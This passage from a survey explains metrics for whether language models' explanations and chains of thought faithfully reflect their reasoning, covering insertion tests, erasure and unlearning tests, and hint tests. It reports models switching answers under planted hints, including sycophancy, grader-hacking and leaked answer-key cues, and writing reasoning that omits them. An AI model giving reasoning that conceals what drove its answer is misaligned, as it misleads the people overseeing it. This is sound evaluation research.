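TVD = ½ × Σ |probability before − probability after|, summed over the labels

In one example, the premise was "Three people are riding a carriage pulled by four horses" and the hypothesis was "The horses are scrawny". Llama 2 70B assigned a probability of 75.0% to "neutral" and 23.6% to "contradiction". After the evaluators inserted "joyous" before "horses" in the premise, those probabilities changed to 4.9% and 94.4%. The total variation distance (TVD) is half of 0.701 + 0.708, or about 0.70. The new explanation mentioned the inserted word: "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny."

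The score is the correlation between TVD and mention over many insertions. If m is the share of explanations that mention the inserted word, then:

CCT = (mean TVD when mentioned − mean TVD when not mentioned) / (standard deviation of TVD) × √(m × (1 − m))

Suppose explanations mention 20% of the insertions. The mean TVD is 0.40 for those and 0.10 for the rest, and the standard deviation over all insertions is 0.30. Then CCT = (0.30 / 0.30) × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.40. A perfect score would be 1, and the score is about 0 when explanations mention words regardless of their influence.

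Siegel and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta, by showing them 20 human-explained examples before each question. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs, and kept the 20% that another model judged most natural. When Llama 2 70B answered first and then explained, the two tests ranked the datasets differently:

| | e-SNLI | ECQA | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
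| Influential insertions left out (lower is better) | 29.3% | 24.1% | 70.0% |
| CCT (higher is better) | 0.411 | 0.083 | 0.172 |

ECQA explanations look the most faithful of the three datasets' under the original test but the least faithful under the correlation (CCT). They are long and tend to repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not those words mattered. Explaining before answering, as in a chain of thought, didn't reliably help. It lowered the 70B model's CCT on e-SNLI to 0.304 and raised it on ComVE to 0.238.

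### Long explanations and rare flips

The CCT needs the probability of each label, which companies don't always provide for their models. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, replace it with the phi-CCT, which correlates two yes-or-no facts: whether the insertion changed the answer, and whether the explanation mentions it. Across their experiments it accounted for 92% of the variance in the CCT, compared with 9% for the original counterfactual test. If TPR is the share of influential insertions that explanations mention, FPR the share of the others that they mention, and k the number of influential insertions divided by the number of others, then:

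phi-CCT = √k × (TPR − FPR) / √[(TPR × k + FPR) × ((1 − TPR) × k + (1 − FPR))]

They found that k has a large effect, because random words seldom change an answer. On ComVE, insertions changed the answers of Qwen 2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, only 1.4% of the time. In an invented example, one model gives full explanations in response to one prompt and brief ones in response to another:

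| Prompt | Mentions influential insertions (TPR) | Mentions others (FPR) | phi-CCT if 10% change the answer | phi-CCT if 1.4% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanations | 60% | 20% | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Brief explanations | 30% | 2% | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The brief explanations score higher even though they omit 70% of the words that changed the answer, because nearly all insertions leave the answer unchanged and mentioning those insertions lowers the correlation. The score also drops by almost half or more when influential insertions become rarer, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed. The visual-model study reports similar instability when few edits change the answer.

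Siegel and colleagues propose F-AUROC to address both problems. They prompt a model for explanations of several lengths, plot TPR against FPR for each, add the points for mentioning nothing and mentioning everything, and measure the area under the outer boundary of the points. The result lies between 0.5 and 1 and doesn't depend on how often insertions change the answer. It is 0.72 for the invented model.

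They applied these metrics to 75 models with 20,000 insertions per dataset. Within each model family, larger models scored higher, and all the metrics rose with task accuracy. They interpret this result cautiously because, on everyday questions, a competent model's real reasons are probably also the most plausible ones. A model that imitates human explanations would then look faithful even if its explanations did not describe its own reasoning. The cases that matter most for oversight are those where people would disapprove of the real reason.

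All of these scores miss some influences. The test inserts single adjectives and adverbs, so it doesn't examine a model's reliance on nouns, numbers or the order of events. If the text already contains a sufficient reason for the answer and the insertion adds another, the answer won't change, and the insertion counts as unimportant even if the model used it. The same redundancy distorts comprehensiveness scores when a comment contains two insults.

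The phi-CCT has also become a training target. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded two models of about eight billion parameters for mentioning insertions that had changed their answers and leaving out those that had not. Scores rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a held-out dataset. An earlier attempt taught the models to predict whether an insertion would change their answer. They learned this about equally well but still didn't mention the inserted words in their explanations, so knowing about an influence and disclosing it seem to be separate skills.

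Cheah and colleagues found no sign that the models were copying the input to collect the reward. But training on inserted random words transferred only partly to inserted phrases that reveal the user's opinion, and only in one of the two models. The models may have learned to report one kind of odd text more than to report their reasons in general. A model's phi-CCT score is also weaker evidence of faithfulness once the model has been trained on the phi-CCT, as with the erasure scores that Hsia and colleagues inflated.

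### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these tests measure self-consistency, which is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Each test edits the input and compares outputs without examining how the model produced them. The computations that produce the explanation may differ completely from those that produce the answer, even if the two outputs agree.

Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result fairly among those who contributed to it. To find a word's value, the evaluator removes different combinations of words and records how much adding this word back changes the probability of an output token, then averages over the combinations. A text with many words has too many combinations to try, so CC-SHAP uses a random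 sample. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Divide each word's Shapley value by the sum of the absolute values for all words, so that the results are comparable between output tokens.
2. Average these shares over all the tokens of the answer, and separately over all the tokens of the explanation.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

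CC-SHAP = Σ aᵢeᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σeᵢ²)

Here aᵢ is word i's share in the answer and eᵢ its share in the explanation. Suppose a model calls the review "long, moving film" favourable, mainly because of "long", but explains that the reviewer was moved. If the shares of "long", "moving" and "film" are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the answer and 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for the explanation, CC-SHAP is 0.23 / 0.54 ≈ 0.43. CC-SHAP doesn't require an edit that changes the answer or a judgement about whether the explanation mentions a word.

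Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and eight existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On e-SNLI, CC-SHAP for explanations written after the answer ranged only from −0.11 to 0.18, so the answers and explanations drew on the input quite differently. CC-SHAP agreed more with the counterfactual test than with any other. They found no trend with model size, unlike Siegel and colleagues, whose later study had far more models and insertions. The existing tests failed on GPT-2, an older and weaker OpenAI model. It hardly reacts to edits, so most of the tests that rely on a changed answer scored it close to 0% or 100%. CC-SHAP still gave a usable score, but took about four minutes of computing per example.

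Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP, too, measures self-consistency, though they think it comes closer to the model's inner workings. Computing Shapley values requires running the model on texts with words removed, so CC-SHAP has the same out-of-distribution problem as erasure scores. It also doesn't account for what the explanation claims about a word. In the example above, the false statement "The film's length didn't affect my verdict" might depend heavily on "long" and so score better than an explanation that never mentions length.

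Siegel and colleagues reply that the counterfactual test reveals something about the model's reasoning. If inserting "joyous" changes the model's probabilities, then its answer depends on that word in that sentence, whatever happens inside the network. Checking whether the explanation reflects this dependence tests faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it. They add that examining a model's internals doesn't guarantee insight into its reasoning either, and cite a method that looked for a model's knowledge in its internal activity but often found unrelated features.

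The reply works for the counterfactual test, which establishes one real dependency and checks the explanation against it. It works less well for input reconstruction, where the answer may change only because the sentence is badly written, and for the noise test, which establishes no particular reason. Even the counterfactual test covers only the word that the evaluator inserted. An explanation that correctly reports "joyous" may still be wrong about why the model leaned towards "neutral" before the change.

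## Applying erasure tests to chain of thought

Because a model reads its chain of thought before answering, evaluators can return to the erasure tests that DeYoung and colleagues built for highlighted words. If q is the question and c the chain of thought, the two ERASER scores carry over as follows:

comprehensiveness: the answer from q and c, compared with the answer from q alone

sufficiency: the answer from q and c, compared with the answer from c alone

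Erasure tests fit chain of thought less closely than they appear to. Deleting highlighted words from a review removes evidence, but a model generates its chain of thought from the question, so deleting that text removes only the model's working. For the 90-kilometre drive at 60 kilometres an hour, the question already determines the sentence "90 divided by 60 is 1.5". A model that can do the division without writing it down will give the same answer when the sentence is deleted.

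Deleting a chain of thought also leaves the model with the whole question, whereas deleting the highlights from a review leaves only part of the input. The best-known early tests never hid the question, so they measured comprehensiveness but not sufficiency.

Most evaluators also count how often the answer changes, not how much probability it loses. On a two-option question, a fall in the original answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 then counts as no effect, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a full one. But counting changes lets evaluators test models whose owners don't release probabilities.

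### Four tests from 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built the tests that much later work starts from. They used an assistant model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and drew 100 chains of thought per question. The chains averaged four sentences. Each test looks for a different way in which the reasoning could mislead a reader:

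- Early answering: the evaluator cuts the chain after each sentence in turn, starting with no sentences at all, and asks for the answer each time. If the later sentences never change the answer, they are probably post-hoc, meaning that the model wrote them when its conclusion was already certain.
- Adding mistakes: another language model rewrites one sentence so that it contains an error, and the model under test continues the chain from there. In one question, 30% of a people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The original chain multiplied the two and reached 7.2%. With 24% changed to 20%, the model reached 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%.
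- Paraphrasing: a language model that can't see the question rewords the beginning of the chain, and the model under test continues. A fall in accuracy would suggest that the original wording carried a code, like the selector that signals its answer with commas.
- Filler tokens: the evaluator replaces the chain with a row of dots. If accuracy rises as the row gets longer, the model is gaining from extra computation that its written reasoning doesn't show.

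For the early answering and adding mistakes tests, Lanham and colleagues computed an area over the curve (AOC). Suppose a model writes four-sentence chains for 100 questions, and it already gives its eventual answer on 50, 60, 70, 90 and 100 of them after reading 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 sentences. When these percentages are plotted against the share of the chain that the model has read and joined with straight lines, the area between the curve and the 100% line is about 0.26. The task's score is the average of these areas across chain lengths, weighted by how common each length is. If 60% of the chains have four sentences and 40% have three, and the area for three-sentence chains is 0.16, the score is 0.6 × 0.26 + 0.4 × 0.16 ≈ 0.22. A higher score means that the answer depended more on the reasoning.

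The name resembles ERASER's AOPC, but here the evaluator always cuts from the end of the chain of thought rather than using an explanation method to rank what to delete. The end is where the model usually states its conclusion.

| Task | AOC, early answering | AOC, adding mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
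| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

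The reasoning changed the final answer on more than 60% of the AQuA questions but on fewer than 10% of those in the three science sets. On LogiQA the answers often changed but accuracy rose by only one point, so the reasoning must have changed nearly as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged, and rows of dots brought no gain, so Lanham and colleagues found no sign of a code in the wording or of hidden computation. Accuracy fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA as the rows grew, which they attributed to the unfamiliar input. The result for dots is weaker evidence, because a model that could use extra computation in ordinary text might not manage it over a long row of dots.

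Lanham and colleagues then compared models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. To save compute, they recorded only how often a model gave the same answer with and without its reasoning, which is early answering with the whole chain removed. On seven of the eight tasks, the model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the largest one. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little from reasoning. On addition problems, models gave the same answer more often when they were larger or the sum was easier. They suggested that anyone who needs faithful reasoning might have to choose a less capable model.

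These results are for 2023 models, but the tests are still in use, with changes that make scores hard to compare. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) adapts them to score single chains. If the model first reaches its final answer after sentence i of N, i/N of the chain counts as faithful. If a guess after the first sentence of a five-sentence chain happened to match the final answer, the chain would therefore score 0.2, however the model used the rest. Lanham and colleagues used filler tokens to look for hidden computation by measuring whether accuracy rises. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the name "filler tokens" but measures whether the answer changes, so its version is a comprehensiveness test with placeholders.

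### The objection that the score tracks accuracy

On ARC Easy, Lanham and colleagues' model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning. With 4% of answers wrong in each case, the two sets of answers could differ on at most 8% of the questions. The test was therefore bound to give a low score there, however much the model relied on its reasoning.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, pursued this with public models: Llama 2, FLAN-T5 and a fine-tuned version of Pythia. They also noticed a fault at the other end of the scale. A weak model may always choose option A, with or without reasoning, and so look completely unfaithful. To correct for this, they asked each model the questions again without reasoning and with the options in a new order:

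unfaithfulness = share of questions with the same answer with and without reasoning

normalised unfaithfulness = unfaithfulness / share of questions on which the model picks the same letter after shuffling

Here is how the correction would treat three invented models on questions with four options:

| Model | Same answer with and without reasoning | Same letter after shuffling | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
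| Always picks A | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Already knows most answers | 95% | 28% | 3.4 |
| Needs the reasoning | 45% | 30% | 1.5 |

The model that always picks A looks like the least faithful of the three before the correction and the most faithful after it. The correction also largely removed the high unfaithfulness scores of the weak real models.

After normalisation, unfaithfulness rose closely with accuracy (R² = 0.74, against 0.025 before). Bentham and colleagues concluded that the measure is too crude, since a more accurate model doesn't necessarily reason less faithfully. The objection is sound, but 0.74 probably overstates the problem, because the normalisation itself depends on accuracy. A model that reliably answers correctly will keep the same letter only about a quarter of the time when the options are reordered, and dividing by this small number raises its unfaithfulness score.

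Some of the 2023 findings held up. Llama 2 models became less faithful with size on both versions of the measure. The Pythia models showed the same dip and rise that Lanham and colleagues had found, though the turn came at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion and was much shallower after normalising. FLAN-T5 showed no trend. Capability therefore seems linked to reliance on written reasoning, at least in some model families. Researchers disagree about whether a model that doesn't need its reasoning is misreporting it.

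### What an unchanged answer shows

If cutting or altering the reasoning changes the answer, the answer depended on the reasoning. An unchanged answer is much harder to interpret because, as Lanham and colleagues say, post-hoc reasoning can be faithful. A model might get 7 × 8 = 56 directly, write "7 × 8 = 56" as its reasoning, and answer 56 with or without that sentence, even though the sentence is a fair account of the answer. Bentham and colleagues suggest that capable models hold the content of the steps in their weights and so can use it even when they aren't asked to write it out.

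A chain of thought may also state the same result more than once. For example, it might read "90 divided by 60 is 1.5. The drive takes 1.5 hours. That is an hour and a half." Deleting any one of these sentences leaves the result in the other two, just as deleting one insult from a hostile comment left the other.

Corrupting the reasoning can reveal reliance that deletion misses, because a wrong step may change the answer even when removing the step would not. On all eight tasks, Lanham and colleagues' scores were higher for adding mistakes than for early answering. The mistakes may not account for all of the difference, because the model also regenerated the rest of the chain with some randomness, so a few answers would have changed anyway. At least 80% of the inserted mistakes were plausible, so up to a fifth may not have tested anything.

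The out-of-distribution objection to ERASER's scores is weaker for chain of thought, because a chain that stops after two complete sentences is ordinary text. But a language model, unlike a sentiment classifier, can repair damaged text. If it corrects a planted mistake or fills in a missing step without comment, its answer will stay the same and will seem not to depend on the reasoning. Silent repair therefore lowers comprehensiveness, whereas damaged text could inflate it for the older classifiers.

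### Hiding the question

The missing half of the pair, sufficiency, came back with work that treats faithfulness as a matter of the path that information takes. Wang and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful if the question affects the answer only through the reasoning:

p(answer | question, reasoning) = p(answer | reasoning)

This has the same form as the sufficiency condition in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, except that the question and reasoning together replace the full text.

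An evaluator can check the condition by deleting the question before the model answers. Wang and colleagues prefer attention masking, which leaves the question in the text but stops the answer tokens from attending to it. Masking keeps the internal states that the model computed for the reasoning tokens while the question was visible, whereas deletion makes the model recompute them without the question. In their experiments, masking gave better accuracy and faithfulness scores.

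Masking also does not isolate the effect of the visible text, because the internal states of the reasoning tokens can carry information about the question that does not appear in the words. A model could pass the test by working out the answer while reading the question and carrying it forward in those states, whatever the visible text said. The same problem arose in earlier rationale models, where a selector that read the whole input could encode its decision in the selection. Wang and colleagues recognise this gap and separately test the effect of changing the visible reasoning.

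They also swap text instead of erasing it, using two measures from earlier work. For the controlled indirect effect, the evaluator replaces the reasoning with reasoning for another answer, and the model's answer should change. For the controlled direct effect, the evaluator keeps the reasoning and replaces the question, and the answer should stay the same. Neither leaves a gap in the text, but the second can penalise a correct answer. If the new question asks about 120 kilometres and the reasoning still divides 90 by 60, a model that correctly answers two hours will lose points.

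### Measuring the flow of information

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, ask for three properties at once, and measure them without designing a new probe for each task. With q for the question, c for the reasoning and a for the answer:

sufficiency: H(a | c), an outside model's uncertainty about the answer after reading only the reasoning (lower is better)

completeness: KL(p(a | q, c) ‖ p(a | c)) (lower is better)

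necessity: KL(p(a | q, c) ‖ p(a | q)) (higher is better)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The evaluator gets p(a | c) by masking attention to the question and p(a | q) by masking attention to the reasoning. Suppose a model gives one of two options a probability of 0.9 when it can read everything, 0.8 when the question is masked and 0.5 when the reasoning is masked. Completeness is then about 0.04 and necessity about 0.37. The older scores for the same model would be 0.1 for sufficiency and 0.4 for comprehensiveness.

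The metric names are easy to confuse. "Completeness" makes the comparison that ERASER calls sufficiency, although it sounds like comprehensiveness, which "necessity" matches. The new "sufficiency" is closest to the leakage check of Hase and colleagues, except that leaking the answer now earns a good score. A chain consisting only of "so the answer is C" does very well.

Jia and colleagues also estimate completeness and necessity from gradients. For each token, they compute how much a small change in that token would affect the error on the answer. The question's share of the total measures the shortcut from question to answer, and the reasoning's share measures dependence on the reasoning. The shares are sums over tokens, so a long chain can probably have a larger share just because it has more tokens.

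To validate the measures, they added hints to difficult science questions and kept the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Four language models then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and found that it did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The entropy measure and both gradient measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful. The KL version of necessity separated the two models clearly but ranked them in the opposite order, because masking the reasoning shifted Qwen's answers less.

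Jia and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the measure that they can't remove by comparing distributions. Redundancy might explain it, because the hint was in the question and a model could reach the hinted answer without reasoning that mentions it. They also trained a model to repair code, and once it was nearly certain of its answers, the KL version of completeness depended heavily on how certain it was. They therefore rely mainly on gradients. The evidence for that choice is thin, because a worthless measure would get a comparison of two models right half the time.

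### One sentence at a time

All of the KL and gradient measures need access to the inside of a model. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, need only its replies. They split a chain into sentences, delete each in turn and record how often the answer changes (necessity). They also offer each sentence without the others and record how often the model still gives its original answer (sufficiency). Their score, Step-Level Reasoning Capacity (SLRC), is:

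SLRC = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

If a chain of thought has six sentences, deleting either of two of them changes the answer, and one sentence is enough to recover it, then SLRC is 0.33 × 0.83 ≈ 0.28.

This test interprets sufficiency in the opposite way from ERASER. In ERASER, a good rationale is enough to answer from, but here a good step is not enough on its own, because real reasoning should need its other steps too. The test also doesn't isolate the step. The published prompt includes the instruction "Based ONLY on" the sentence but then repeats the film review, so a model that can judge the review directly will recover its answer from any sentence, even an uninformative one.

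Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 models. For a selection of them, each cell gives necessity, sufficiency and SLRC.

| Model | Sentiment of film reviews | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% / 98.2% / 0.000 | 8.8% / 80.3% / 0.017 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% / 91.4% / 0.013 | 4.8% / 88.7% / 0.005 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% / 79.5% / 0.034 | 1.4% / 90.9% / 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% / 44.3% / 0.222 | 91.3% / 5.7% / 0.861 |
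| o4-mini | 88.3% / 1.6% / 0.869 | 87.5% / 1.7% / 0.860 |

They conclude that most models write "decorative" reasoning, and that only models trained on reasoning tasks by reinforcement learning use their steps. They also describe a middle case, scaffolding, in which reasoning greatly improves accuracy but no single sentence matters. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of the mathematics problems with reasoning and 2% without, yet deleting one sentence changed its answer only 1% of the time. Erasing the whole chain and erasing one sentence lead to opposite conclusions about such a model, as would be expected if its sentences repeat each other's results.

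Several of these figures look wrong. The sentiment task has two labels, so even a model that guessed at random would match its original answer half the time. o4-mini matched its original answer in only 1.6% of the sufficiency tests, even though it could still see the review. Removing a few sentences can't explain this, but a program that counted empty or odd replies as changed answers could. Kimi-K2.5 reportedly classified 0% of the reviews correctly without reasoning under three different prompts, which is also far below chance. Basu and Chakraborty did find one such error in their answer-reading program. It had given Claude Opus a necessity of 73% on a news-classification task, and the corrected figure was 3.5%.

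Their reply to the redundancy objection also fails. They argue that if k separate routes each lead to the answer, deleting one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so necessity is at most 1/k. They conclude that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But the inequality implies at most 1,000 routes, not at least 1,000. Two routes are enough to bring necessity down to zero, because deleting a step from one leaves the other intact. We should therefore expect low necessity from any model that gives two good reasons for calling a film bad.

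### Dependence between the steps

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look at every link in the chain, not only the last one. Their method compares the steps that a sentence logically needs with the steps that the model in fact draws on:

1. A strong language model works out, for each step and for the answer, the smallest set of earlier steps that supports it.
2. The evaluator compares the tested model's predictions for that step in three conditions: with all earlier steps in view, with only the supporting ones, and with none. The question is always in view.
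3. D₁ is the difference that the non-supporting steps make, and D₂ the difference that the supporting steps make.

unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

If the supporting steps account for 1.6 units of the model's dependence and the other steps for 0.4, unfaithfulness is 0.4 / 2.0, or 0.2. This is Carton and colleagues' normalised sufficiency with the scale reversed. Liu and colleagues add a second score, inefficiency, which is the share of dependence on steps that don't lead to the answer.

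They checked the scores by giving models private information and telling them not to mention it. When Qwen3-30B received its own earlier answer, with a note that an expert thought it correct, unfaithfulness at the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on a set of mathematics problems, but unfaithfulness over the whole chain did not rise. When the model received an outline of the solution instead, whole-chain unfaithfulness rose from 17.7% to 18.9%. Both increases were small, but they occurred where expected. Unfaithfulness at the answer also correlated with uncertainty about the answer, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80 across models and datasets. Neither score had a consistent relation to whether the answer was right, which is some evidence against the charge that the scores are accuracy measures in disguise.

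Inefficiency responded more strongly, falling from 35.6% to 17.7% on the same mathematics problems when the prompt asked for no redundant steps. Removing the inefficient steps and asking for the answer again changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. Basu and Chakraborty's test would count such steps as decoration, but here they count as inefficiencies in a chain that may otherwise be faithful.

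The score does not show whether a model's reasoning was post-hoc, which the 2023 tests examined most closely. The model sees the question in all three conditions, so if it answers directly from the question, it depends very little on any earlier step, and the formula divides one tiny number by another. The method also relies on a language model to decide which steps support which, though Liu and colleagues report similar results with different models in that role.

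The terms in this work overlap with each other and with the older ones:

| Term | What the evaluator compares | Older counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness (Bentham and colleagues) | Answers with and without the reasoning | Comprehensiveness, reversed, in unchanged answers |
| Sufficiency (Jia and colleagues) | An outside model's certainty from the reasoning alone | Leakage check |
| Completeness (Jia and colleagues) | Predictions with and without the question | Sufficiency |
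| Necessity (Jia and colleagues) | Predictions with and without the reasoning | Comprehensiveness |
| Necessity (Basu and Chakraborty) | Answers with and without one sentence | Comprehensiveness of that sentence |
| Sufficiency (Basu and Chakraborty) | The original answer and the answer from the question plus one sentence | None (the rest of the input stays in view) |
| Unfaithfulness (Liu and colleagues) | Predictions from all earlier steps, from supporting steps and from none | One minus normalised sufficiency |

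### Erasing a step from the weights

If a capable model holds the content of its reasoning in its weights, deleting the text won't show whether it uses that content. To test for this, Bentham and colleagues proposed finding the parameters that store a reasoning step, disturbing them, and comparing the effect on the answer with the effect of disturbing random parameters.

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) carried out a version of the erasure test in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. Their method, FUR (Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps), uses unlearning, which is further training that makes a model less likely to produce particular content. The evaluator splits a chain into steps and unlearns them one at a time, checking after each whether the model's answer changes. The resulting score measures what they call parametric faithfulness,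 while deleting text measures contextual faithfulness.

The training has to remove the step without wrecking the model. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) gives the objective as a sum of two terms, to be made as small as possible:

loss = λ₁ × (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p_new / p_old)^β) + λ₂ × KL(new model ‖ old model) on retained steps

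p_old and p_new are the probabilities of the unwanted step before and after training, and the constants λ₁, λ₂ and β set the balance. With β = 1, the first average starts at 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39 and falls to about 0.19 when the step is a tenth as likely as before. The second term penalises any change in the model's predictions on a sample of steps from other chains in the same dataset.

Two checks show whether the surgery worked. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* gives them as formulas, in a 2025 study that applies FUR:

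efficacy = (p_old − p_new) / p_old

specificity = share of other questions on which the model's answer stays the same

If unlearning cuts a step's probability from 0.20 to 0.04, its efficacy is 0.8. Tutek and colleagues report good efficacy, with specificity and MMLU scores largely unchanged. Across four models and five multiple-choice datasets, unlearning a key step often changed the answer. The altered models also wrote new chains of thought supporting different answers, which suggests that the training had removed more than the step's wording.

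Like ROAR, FUR examines a model that differs from the original, though the change is far smaller than training a new one. The test can still miss a real dependence if the weights store the same fact in a second form. A changed answer shows that the model needed something the unlearning removed, but not that it used the step in the way the chain describes. The model may have recalled the fact directly, without reasoning.

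A more damaging possibility is that unlearning changes answers regardless of what it removes. Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* with two controls, making models unlearn irrelevant knowledge and making them unlearn text with its words shuffled. Neither should count as removing a reason for the answer, yet both produced substantial parametric faithfulness scores. The controls also helped explain why scores vary so much with model size and chain length, so some of that variation comes from the training rather than the reasoning. FUR scores therefore need a control, just as ERASER scores needed a comparison with random words.

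## Applying observer and input-change tests to chain of thought

An evaluator can also change the question instead of the reasoning, as Atanasova and colleagues did with their insertion test for short explanations. The hint test does the same with chain of thought, but the inserted text points to a particular wrong answer. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, and the evaluator asks again after adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model now answers C, and its reasoning defends C without mentioning the professor, the reasoning has left out what changed the answer.

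### Planting a hint

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the test to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 planted cues in prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks for language models. Some cues were patterns in the position of the answers, and others attributed an answer to an authority. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their reasoning.

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. They planted six kinds of hint in exam and science questions and counted only the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it. Training that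 rewarded only the outcome raised the acknowledgement rates modestly before they levelled off.

Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 newer or comparable open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option, chosen at random. Claude Sonnet 4 then read the reasoning in the cases that counted and judged whether it relied on the hint, not just mentioned it.

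| Hint | What the evaluator does | Answers that moved to the hinted option | Share whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Claims that the model chose the option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | Claims that a Stanford professor favours it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Adds a tag that looks like an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | Claims that the automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
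| Unethical information | Claims that it comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| Visual pattern | Moves the option to position A | 186 | not scored |

The overall rate was 69.7%, and single models ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Model size explained almost none of the variation (R² = 0.07). Models acknowledged social pressure least often and hints that amounted to cheating most often.

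DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, against 39% in the 2025 study. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the company may have updated the model, and that the judge had a looser standard for what counts as an acknowledgement. Hint-test rates therefore depend on the hint's wording and the judge as well as the model, so rates from two studies are hard to compare.

All of these hints pointed to wrong answers, which may make them easier to notice. Young cites Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

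The result also depends on which text the evaluator reads. A keyword search found some acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. But the models were prompted to select exactly one answer, and a reply that gives little more than a letter has no room for an acknowledgement.

### Which cases count

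A model may switch to the hinted option by coincidence. Its reasoning then has no hint to acknowledge, and the case wrongly counts as unfaithful. An evaluator can estimate how often this happens from the switches to options that nobody hinted at. If p is the share of questions on which the model switches to the hinted option, q the share on which it switches to some other option, and n the number of options, then:

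share of switches caused by the hint ≈ 1 − [q / (n − 2)] / p

corrected rate = acknowledged share / share caused by the hint

Suppose that, on four-option questions, a model switches to the hinted option 20% of the time and to the two remaining options a combined 4% of the time. Chance would account for about 2 of the 20 points, so the hint caused about 90% of the switches to the hinted option. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 63% of those switches, the corrected rate is 0.63 / 0.9 = 70%. This estimate assumes that chance switches are spread evenly across the other options. They probably favour the correct one, which would make the corrected rate slightly too high.

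Young set the models to their least random setting and counted every switch. For their mechanistic tests in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) kept only the questions that the model got right without the hint. This discards questions on which the model was guessing anyway, but it also cut their sample from 112 cases to 48.

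### What the hint test gains and loses

The insertion test has to search for a word that changes the answer, whereas with a hint the evaluator chooses the cause in advance. That cause can be something people would object to, such as flattery or a leaked answer key, which the insertion test's random adjectives seldom resemble.

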